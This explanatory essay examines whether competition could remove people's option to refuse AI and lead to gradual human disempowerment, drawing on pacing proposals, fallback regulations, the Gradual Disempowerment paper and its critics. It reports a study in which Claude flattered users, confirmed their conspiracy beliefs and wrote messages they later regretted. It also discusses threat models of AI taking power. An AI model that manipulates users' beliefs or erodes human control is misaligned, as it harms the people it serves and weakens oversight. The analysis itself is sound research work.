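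Anthropic announced on 30 November that it had delayed pretraining its next model from November to January. Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of text. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company wanted to improve security and alignment and that no incident had prompted the delay. Amodei, Anthropic's CEO, called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are "rarely more than a few months apart". He also said they are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models, in a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026).

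Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimate that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks this is slightly too low, but notes that Anthropic's research continues in the meantime. The new model will start late but can presumably use better methods. A company that holds back alone can therefore lose a lot of ground to competitors while having little effect on when dangerous capabilities arrive. In this case, the delay could set Anthropic back roughly six weeks in its race with other companies and give everyone else two or three more days.

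Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days before it uses each new frontier model for research on making AI more capable. Amodei wants a law to set a longer wait, initially 60 to 90 days. The forecasters expect these waits to achieve more than the training delay, because a company would wait again after each new model.

| Waiting period | Delay before AI fully automates AI research | Delay before AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
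|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

These are medians with wide margins of error, and the forecasters assume that companies keep to the waits as progress speeds up. For the longer wait, they also generously assume that it starts in January 2027 and covers even small improvements.

People disagree about how much one country can do alone. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls stopping AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build it first. He believes the right choices can make the risks very small. Lifland thinks making them that small would take many years of slower progress, far longer than America's lead over China, and so would probably require an international agreement.

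RogerDearnaley, commenting on StanislavKrym's post, explains why a worried company might not stop alone. If it thinks AI has an 80% chance of going well in its own hands and 60% in a rival's, it expects stopping to make the outcome worse. But several companies can believe this about themselves, and then none of them stops. Amodei hopes for a "race to the top", in which companies copy each other's safety practices to attract staff and customers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees that this happens but objects that Anthropic's effort to stay ahead also pushes its rivals to race.

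The companies have talked about slowing down together. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that at a September staff meeting, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, raised the idea of a pause coordinated with rivals. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that the world needed "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier", not just one-off decisions to slow down.

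Six companies signed an accord at the White House on 29 September. It covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord creates no binding rules (Kanchwala, 2026, *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*).

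OpenAI has since proposed that all developers show that their safeguards work before they pass agreed levels of capability. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) explains that OpenAI considers shared rules necessary because a company that holds back alone can fall behind, but hasn't said where the limits should be. By early December, the two leading companies had each slowed down on their own and asked for a joint limit, but they had no agreement that would stop a competitor from breaking it.

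### Keeping the means to go back

Some industries already have to stay able to work without their usual machines. An American airline pilot must have made at least three take-offs and landings in the past 90 days to carry passengers. In 2013, after a crash near Buffalo that killed 50 people, the Federal Aviation Administration also required every American airline to train its pilots to recover when a plane stalls or goes out of control. It estimated that the new rules would cost $274 million to $354 million and bring $689 million in benefits.

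Electricity grids need a fallback because most power stations need electricity to start up. American grid operators must arrange for some stations that can start by themselves after a blackout. They must also have a backup for their control centre and test it every year. PJM, which runs the grid for about 65 million people, has paid roughly $70 million a year, or about $1 per person, for these self-starting stations.

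People can be part of the fallback too. In December 2015, hackers cut power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine. Crews drove to the substations, operated the switches by hand, and restored power within hours. They could do this because the equipment still had manual controls and they knew how to use them.

EU rules that took effect in January 2025 require banks and insurers to plan how they would leave a technology supplier that supports their most important work. Another EU law, the Data Act, makes it easier to switch cloud providers and is due to abolish switching charges in January 2027. These rules help firms steer their use of AI more than they help them refuse it, because a bank that changes AI suppliers is still delegating to AI.

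A duty to maintain a fallback for AI could be limited to the most urgent work. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a region's hospitals take 1,000 scans a day, of which 150 are urgent. A radiologist without AI reads a scan in ten minutes and can read for seven hours a day. The region would need about 24 radiologists to read every scan without AI, but only four to read the urgent ones. It would need a few more to cover nights and holidays, and all of them would need regular practice. This reserve would let the region cope with an outage, but to keep the option of abandoning AI, the region would also need to be able to train many more radiologists.

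Regulators could make hospitals switch off the AI for a day to test whether staff can still do the work without it. A written procedure for working manually would be weaker evidence, because it might satisfy an inspector even if nobody could follow it.

| Measure | Whom it binds | What it helps with most | What could undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 22 | Organisations that make important decisions about people in the EU | Permission, staying power | Reviewers who can't do the work themselves |
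| AI Act oversight | Makers and users of high-risk AI in the EU | Oversight | Further delay, poorly trained overseers |
| Illinois therapy law | Therapists and companies selling therapy in the state | Staying power, fallback capacity | General chatbots |
| Writers' contract | Major studios | Permission, staying power | Non-union producers, a weaker later contract |
| Dockworkers' contract | East and Gulf coast employers | Staying power, fallback capacity | Automated ports elsewhere, expiry in 2030 |
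| One developer's delay | That developer | Time to prepare | Other developers |
| Fallback duties | Firms in a regulated industry | Fallback capacity, staying power | Rising costs, neglect after years without a failure |

These measures do least to help a person afford to refuse alone. A tax on automated tasks would narrow the gap between that person's costs and a rival's, but it too would have to apply to their main rivals.

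### What does preserving refusal cost?

Critics can fairly call some preserved human work wasteful. New Jersey has banned drivers from pumping their own petrol since 1949, which protects attendants' jobs but preserves no useful fallback, because drivers could learn the work in a minute. Job guarantees at ports may be partly like this. Protecting incomes can be a good, separate reason for such rules, but paying people directly might be cheaper. Fallback capacity is worth paying for where a failure would do serious harm and the skill takes years to rebuild, as with running a power grid or reading urgent scans.

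A more serious problem arises if a rule harms people by denying them better decisions by AI. In a Swedish trial with more than 100,000 women, breast screening with AI found 29% more cancers than standard screening by two radiologists, and reduced the radiologists' reading work by 44%. Banning AI from breast screening would probably delay the discovery of some cancers. But a hospital can preserve its radiologists' skills by having them read some of the scans alone before the AI checks them. The hospital saves less time this way, but patients still benefit from the AI.

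That compromise doesn't help someone who can't get an appointment with a human. In an American trial published in 2025, depression symptoms fell by about half on average in people who used a therapy chatbot for four weeks, much more than in people on a waiting list. The trial didn't compare the chatbot with a human therapist, and because staff monitored the conversations, it doesn't show that unsupervised chatbots are safe. But it suggests Illinois's ban could harm people who have no therapist. The state could instead allow supervised trials, as Utah has done with prescriptions.

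Strict rules can also move work elsewhere without reducing the use of AI. This depends on whether a rule applies based on the customer's location or the producer's. A foreign bank that lends to people in France has to obey Article 22, so it gains nothing by keeping its computers in Singapore. A French bank also has to obey the article when it lends to people in Singapore, but its local rivals there don't. Europe can therefore protect refusal in its own market much more easily than it can protect European firms that compete abroad. A government can exempt exports from a rule, but then it gives up on refusal in the industries where foreign competition is strongest.

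## Does losing the option to refuse make disempowerment likely?

Hardly anyone in a rich country could refuse to use electricity, but people there still decide how companies produce and sell it. Britain's government took over the country's electricity companies in 1948, and a later government began selling the industry to private investors in 1990. Nobody had to give up electricity to bring about either change. Regulators set safety standards and cap some prices, and voters can replace the politicians who give regulators their powers.

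The argument that competition could cost people control of AI has a gap. If people could no longer refuse AI, they would depend on it only about as much as they depend on electricity. To be disempowered, they would also have to lose the ability to steer it.

### Exit and voice

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman described two ways to respond when a company or government gets worse. People can leave (exit) or stay and try to change it (voice). Refusing AI is a kind of exit, while steering it takes voice, which includes votes, lawsuits and strikes as well as complaints.

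A company listens more carefully to customers who might leave, so losing the option to leave (exit) can weaken their ability to influence it by complaining (voice). But Hirschman noticed that having an exit can also weaken voice. Nigeria's railways kept performing badly after lorries began to compete with them. The customers who cared most about good service switched to lorries, so the railways lost the people most likely to complain, and public money covered the losses. If those customers had been unable to switch, they might have forced the railways to improve.

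People who can't opt out of an automated system can sometimes still challenge it successfully. In the 2010s, Australia's government used an automated scheme, later known as Robodebt, to claim money back from welfare recipients. It spread each person's annual income evenly over the year to estimate whether they had received too much, so many people got bills for money they didn't owe. They couldn't switch to another welfare agency, but some sued. In November 2019 the government conceded in court that a debt calculated this way was unlawful, and in 2020 it promised to refund A$721 million.

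The victims of Robodebt waited years for this, and they needed judges, journalists and opposition politicians to take their side. Whether people can steer a system they can't leave depends on the bargaining power they still have.

### Why institutions need people

Jan Kulveit and five co-authors argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that AI could take away people's bargaining power. Economies, states and cultures serve people partly because they need human labour and thought. If AI supplied both more cheaply, these institutions could thrive without serving people. This could happen without any AI seizing power or making a sudden leap in ability.

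Dependence on electricity didn't disempower people, because the electricity industry depended on workers. In the winter of 1973–74, industrial action by British coal miners led the government to limit most businesses to three days of electricity a week. The prime minister called an early election and lost. The miners had this power because nobody could do without electricity and somebody had to dig the coal. If AI had run the mines entirely, there would have been no miners to strike.

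AI could weaken the influence people have through spending and voting, as well as through strikes. Companies make what people can pay for, so people who lose their wages lose influence over what companies make. Elections also depend on people being willing to enforce the results. The coup attempted by Soviet hardliners in August 1991 collapsed partly because soldiers wouldn't storm the Russian parliament. A leader whose police and soldiers were obedient machines would have less to fear from ignoring an election.

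David Duvenaud, one of Kulveit's co-authors, thinks competition used to benefit ordinary people, because countries that educated their citizens and gave them political power built stronger armies and more productive economies. "Life can only get so bad when you're needed," he told the interviewer Robert Wiblin. Rich democracies also spend heavily on pensioners, most of whom no longer work, so being needed can't be the whole explanation for good treatment. But pensioners vote, and younger voters expect to grow old, so the treatment of pensioners is weak evidence of what would happen if a state needed nobody's work.

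Kulveit and his co-authors compare a state that lives on AI profits to a rentier state, which gets most of its money from a resource such as oil instead of from taxing its people. Saudi Arabia, for example, doesn't tax its citizens' wages and has no elected parliament. Political scientists disagree about how far oil is to blame for the lack of democracy in such states. Michael Ross found in 2001 that oil-rich countries tended to be less democratic, after allowing for other differences. In 2011 Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over much longer periods and found that they didn't generally become less democratic as they came to rely more on oil and minerals.

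Norway was already a stable democracy when it found oil in 1969, and it has remained one. This suggests that strong institutions can survive a windfall, which is encouraging for democracies that adopt AI. But AI could replace workers, officials and soldiers, which oil didn't do in Norway, so it could take away much more of the public's bargaining power.

People may also stop learning a skill before AI can replace it, which Kulveit and his co-authors call "anticipatory disinvestment". Suppose, with made-up numbers, that training as a radiologist takes five years, costs $300,000 in fees and lost pay, and then raises a person's income by $50,000 a year. A radiologist would have to work for six years to recover the cost. A student who expects AI to take over in ten years would have only five years to do so, and would choose another career. If enough students did the same, hospitals would run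 short of radiologists and come to need AI, even if the forecast was wrong. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists. Students mostly ignored him, which was fortunate, because American hospitals were still short of radiologists nearly a decade later.

People can often use one institution to correct another, as when governments limited working hours in factories. Kulveit and his co-authors fear that AI would weaken these checks all at once. A government might try to protect human jobs, but companies that profit from replacing people could spend some of that profit lobbying and winning over the public. If they succeeded, they would have more to spend. Governments could also use AI to influence what people see and believe, which would make it harder for opponents to organise. People who resisted these pressures would lose their positions to people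 who didn't.

They conclude that humanity could lose its influence permanently and might even die out, because people need a lot of land, energy and other resources that an economy run by AI could use for something else. They also say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for preventing this. They explain the direction of the pressures but give little idea of how strong they would be.

### Earlier warnings

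Other researchers had described parts of this process. In *What Failure Looks Like* (2019), Paul Christiano warned that AI would be better at achieving what people can measure, such as fewer reported crimes, than what they want, such as safety. The figures could keep improving while people understood less of what was happening. Andrew Critch (2021) imagined a "production web" of automated companies that trade mainly with each other. Shutting down one of them would achieve little, because another would take over its business.

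Dan Hendrycks compared competition to evolution in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023). In his account, the AI systems that spread would be those best at getting people to adopt and keep them, which might not be those that served people best. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang also described people gradually losing control of systems they can't do without, but their main subject was rivalry between states. They suggested governments might hold back from the most dangerous AI projects for fear that a rival would sabotage those projects.

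### Would AI warn its users?

An AI that faithfully served its users could warn them that they were losing power and advise them on how to keep it. Tom Davidson raises this objection in *thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, a set of rough notes with one of the most detailed critiques of the argument. The objection assumes that researchers have solved alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their developers or users intend. Davidson can't see why presidents and the heads of AI companies would then compete until they had all lost power, since there are only a few dozen of them, they deal with each other repeatedly, and a truthful AI could tell them where their competition was leading.

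This objection doesn't require anyone to be public-spirited. A shareholder who wants to stay rich and a politician who wants to stay in office both have selfish reasons to ask for such advice and follow it.

A warning is less useful to someone who can't act on it alone. In Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's model of layoffs, every firm could foresee the shared loss and still had no reason to hold back. Some defenders of Kulveit's argument imagine two rival groups of people with AI systems. One group tells its AI to make the group as powerful as possible. The other gives its AI the same instruction but adds that people must stay in charge. If that requirement makes the second group's AI any less effective at gaining power, the first group gets ahead, and its members may no longer be in charge.

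How much this matters depends on whether the second group's loss is one-time or ongoing. Suppose the two groups start equally powerful and the first group's resources grow by 10% a year.

| Cost to the second group of keeping people in charge | Its share of their combined resources after 50 years |
|---|---|
| A single loss of 10% at the start | 47% |
| One percentage point of growth each year | 39% |
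| Five percentage points of growth each year | 9% |

Critics expect something like the first row. An aligned AI could run a business at full speed without asking permission for anything, then let its owners decide what to do with the profits. Defenders expect the disadvantage to recur, because people would have to check each new generation of AI. For example, an AI might offer its users a successor that would beat their rivals but had only a 90% chance of being aligned. A group that accepted ten such offers would have about a 35% chance that all ten successors were aligned.

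Davidson also considers whether companies would sell truthful AI. Customers might prefer a system that flatters them and plays down distant risks, and companies might avoid selling one that makes the companies themselves look bad. He thinks this is possible but doubts that AI would be untruthful enough to hide a looming disaster, because people need it to be truthful about things they can check, and that truthfulness might carry over to other subjects.

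### Could owners and voters change course?

People could lose their wages and still have an income. Davidson points out that if AI systems do all the work and receive no wages, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are people. If AI systems did earn wages, governments could tax them heavily and give the money to people. Rich people would still decide which films and news to pay for. He therefore expects the process to concentrate power in a few people rather than take it from everyone. He guesses that if alignment is solved, universal disempowerment is ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

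The difference matters less to someone with no shares, no job and a vote that no longer counts, who can't meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes whether an AI or a billionaire holds the power. Davidson accepts that this is a serious danger and could happen through market competition without anyone plotting to seize power. Even leaders may have less freedom than he assumes, since a chief executive can stop only her own company.

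In *Gradual Disempowerment, Shell Games and Flinches* (2025), Kulveit compares many of the objections he hears to a shell game, in which a trickster hides a pea under one of several shells and keeps moving it. When asked how people will keep their economic influence, someone answers that the government will tax AI and share out the money. When asked why the government would keep doing so once it no longer needed taxpayers, they say voters would insist. When asked how voters would stay well informed if AI produced most of the news, they say people would pay for news they trusted, which assumes that people still have economic influence. Kulveit adds that people often flinch from the problem and discuss a more familiar one instead, such as how to align a single AI.

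Kulveit is right that each answer assumes another institution still works, but institutions that depend on each other can also support each other. Voters who still have wages and reliable news could pass a law that protects them after they lose those wages. Davidson suggests that a government could tax AI, give everyone some of the money, and require them to invest it and spend only the returns. A person with $200,000 invested at 5% would receive $10,000 a year without depending on an annual vote in parliament. They would still depend on courts to protect their property, so the law would work best if voters passed it while they had plenty of other power.

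Davidson also argues that because the process is gradual, people can wait and deal with problems as they appear, with better AI to help them. Waiting is sensible for problems that stay easy to fix, but it is risky when delay makes them harder to fix, as when nobody trains the people who would have to take over from AI, or when the people best placed to act are the ones gaining power.

### Software has beaten people before

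In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, and a chess program on a phone can now beat any human player. People still run chess, and they ban computer help from their tournaments. Accountants depend on spreadsheets that calculate far better than they do, but people still control the companies that use them. Control doesn't require greater skill, since company boards routinely direct engineers who understand the products much better than the directors do.

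These are good reasons to reject the idea that people lose control of anything that outperforms them, but they apply less to AI that could do nearly everything. Spreadsheets took over the arithmetic, but companies still needed accountants for plenty of other work. A board that distrusts its engineers can hire other engineers to check what they say. If no person understood the product, the board would have to get its second opinion from another AI.

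Chess is also unusually easy to protect, because spectators want to see people play. Few other customers care as much about who does the work.

### Is losing relative power bad?

In a comment on Kulveit's announcement of the paper, Matthew Barnett questioned whether the outcome would be bad. Europe's aristocrats lost much of their relative power during the industrial revolution, but they didn't all become worse off, and most other people gained. He argued that people could similarly prosper by trading with AI systems that had different goals. He added that AI systems might themselves deserve moral consideration, in which case it would be wrong to count only what happens to humans.

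People can become richer even as their share of the economy shrinks. If the world economy grew a hundredfold while people's share of it fell from 100% to 5%, they would have five times as much as before. They might still struggle to buy things whose supply can't easily grow, such as land. If AI companies wanted land for data centres and power stations, its price could rise faster than people's incomes.

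Critics asked Barnett what people could offer in trade if AI did almost everything better. He replied that they could live off the land, businesses and investments they owned, as retired people live on savings. He also argued that each of us is already far weaker than everyone else put together, and the law protects us anyway. That is true, but the people who make and enforce the law have needs much like ours and benefit from the same protections. AI systems that didn't need those protections would have less reason to maintain them.

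Bales's *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* is mainly about AI systems that actively seize power, but its distinction between incapacitation and disenfranchisement is useful here. People are incapacitated if they can't build a good life, and disenfranchised if humanity loses its influence over where civilisation is heading. Barnett's prosperous investors wouldn't be incapacitated and would still command resources, but they could be disenfranchised, and their comfort would then depend on decisions they had no part in. Some people might accept that arrangement, but they would find it hard to get out of later.

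### Evidence from conversations

AI could also weaken people's voice by distorting what they believe and want. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for signs of this in 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week of December 2025. Two of the four authors had also worked on *Gradual Disempowerment*. They counted people as disempowered if they had false beliefs about their situation, made value judgements that weren't really their own, or acted against their values. Losing a skill didn't count by itself, as when someone who has GPS can no longer navigate by the stars.

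To protect privacy, AI models read and rated the conversations. On a test set, more than 95% of their ratings were within one level of human ratings on a four-level scale.

| What the models looked for | Share of conversations |
|---|---|
| Severe risk of distorting the user's view of reality | 0.076%, or about 1 in 1,300 |
| Signs that the user had come to believe something false | 0.048%, or about 1 in 2,100 |
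| Signs that the user had acted against their own values | 0.018%, or about 1 in 5,600 |

In some of the worst cases, Claude confirmed users' beliefs that they were the target of a conspiracy. Other users regretted sending a partner or relative a message that Claude had written, saying things like "it wasn't me". Personal subjects carried more risk than technical ones. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least a moderate risk of some kind of distortion, compared with less than 1% of those about software.

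Users rated these riskier conversations higher than average. This supports the concern that companies competing for users could end up offering AI that tells people what they want to hear. But ratings were well below average when users had acted on the AI's advice and regretted it. So users object when they notice the harm, but they may not notice that they have come to believe something false.

The risks also became more common between late 2024 and late 2025 in a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated. Sharma and colleagues can't say why. Claude, the people who chose to give ratings, or the problems they were willing to discuss may have changed.

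The true rates of harm are probably higher than those in the table, because someone who regrets following Claude's advice may never return to say so. Even much higher rates would be weak evidence about whether a society could change its laws on AI, because Sharma and colleagues measured what happened to individuals. They describe gradual disempowerment as a more permanent and structural problem, but suggest one possible link. If people working with AI produce more than people working alone but express their own values less faithfully, competition could fill the economy with work that reflects human values less and less.

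### What 272 experts expected

Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 experts in late 2025 to judge 24 risks over the following five years (*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The experts answered in three rounds and could change their answers after reading each other's reasons. Two of the risks are closely related to the argument about refusal.

| Risk | Chance of catastrophic harm by 2030 with no new measures | With practical, cost-effective measures |
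|---|---|---|
| Competitive dynamics, meaning a race that leads to unsafe AI | 16.6% | 7% |
| Power centralisation | 18.0% | 11% |

These figures estimate the chance of catastrophic harm, which is a broader category than disempowerment. Harm counted as catastrophic if it killed more than a million people, cost more than $100 billion, or did intangible damage on the scale of a civilisation. A loss of $100 billion is about a third of 1% of annual American GDP. The category also included "authoritarian lock-in", which would be far closer to disempowerment. An expert who put the chance at 18% could have been thinking of a $100 billion loss or of authoritarian lock-in.

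Experts also rated only the risks they knew most about, and people often specialise in a risk because they think it is serious. Their answers are more useful for comparing risks. They expected practical measures to cut the danger from competition by more than half but the danger from concentrated power by only about two fifths. Saeri and colleagues didn't specify the measures, so each expert may have imagined different ones. Still, the experts evidently thought people could do a good deal to steer AI, at least until 2030.

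### Multiplying the steps

One could estimate the chance of disempowerment by giving each of the argument's five steps a probability and multiplying them. If each step has a 70% chance of happening once the earlier ones have, the chance of all five is 0.7⁵, or about 17%. At 90% each, it is about 59%. Two people who both think every step is likely can therefore disagree about whether disempowerment is likely.

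The calculation is correct only if each probability takes the earlier steps into account. People often judge each step separately, which can give a very different answer if the same cause affects several steps. Suppose AI is equally likely to turn out extremely useful or only moderately useful. If it is extremely useful, each step has a 95% chance. If it is moderately useful, each has a 45% chance. Each step then has a 70% chance on average, and multiplying those averages for all five steps gives 17%, but the actual chance of all five is about 40%.

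One step can also make another less likely. If people became alarmed as skills disappeared, they might agree to refuse together. If that alarm cut the chance of joint refusal failing from 70% to 40%, and the other steps stayed at 70%, the overall probability would fall from 17% to about 10%.

Other routes to disempowerment raise its overall probability. A coup, for example, might take away people's ability to steer AI while many of them still had the skills to work without it. If other routes had a 20% chance and were independent of the five steps, the chance of disempowerment by any route would be about 33%. The estimate for the five steps also depends on how someone divides up the same argument. If each step were split in two and all ten parts were given a 70% chance, the chance that all of them hold would fall to about 3%.

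Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, warn against a similar mistake. They explain that multiplying the chances of avoiding extinction, the irreversible collapse of civilisation and permanent disempowerment won't generally give the chance of avoiding all three, because the outcomes may be related. They offer no estimate of their own. Nobody has measured any of the probabilities for the five steps, so 17% and 59% show how sensitive the answer is and shouldn't be taken as forecasts.

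### Possible, likely and permanent

Losing the option to refuse to delegate to AI could disempower people. After trying to construct the best case for this, even Davidson concluded that the threat was coherent, including if alignment is solved, although he didn't think it was large in that case.

Whether disempowerment is likely is much more disputed. In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, Mowshowitz treats it as the default outcome even if each AI served its user well, and doubts that humans would survive it for long. The evidence doesn't settle the matter. It shows that AI misleads some individuals and that experts worry about competition and concentrated power, but not that governments are losing the ability to regulate AI because they depend on it. When governments have failed to act, it has often been because they chose not to or disagreed with each other. That distinction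 would matter little if they kept failing to act until they no longer had the power to.

A claim that disempowerment is permanent requires separate evidence. According to Sienicki and Sienicki, people are permanently disempowered only if they have lost meaningful influence and have no realistic way to get it back. Delegation, dependence or a temporary loss of control alone isn't enough. People can keep meaningful influence without understanding or supervising everything AI does, but they need to be able to challenge its decisions and change its goals. By this standard, the victims of Robodebt were never permanently disempowered, because they could still go to court.

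People have recovered power after losing it for decades. Spain held free elections in 1977, after nearly 40 years of dictatorship under Francisco Franco. But Franco's government needed Spanish workers, officials and soldiers throughout, and strikes helped persuade his successors that they couldn't govern as he had. A government that had AI to do all that work could have waited out the strikes.
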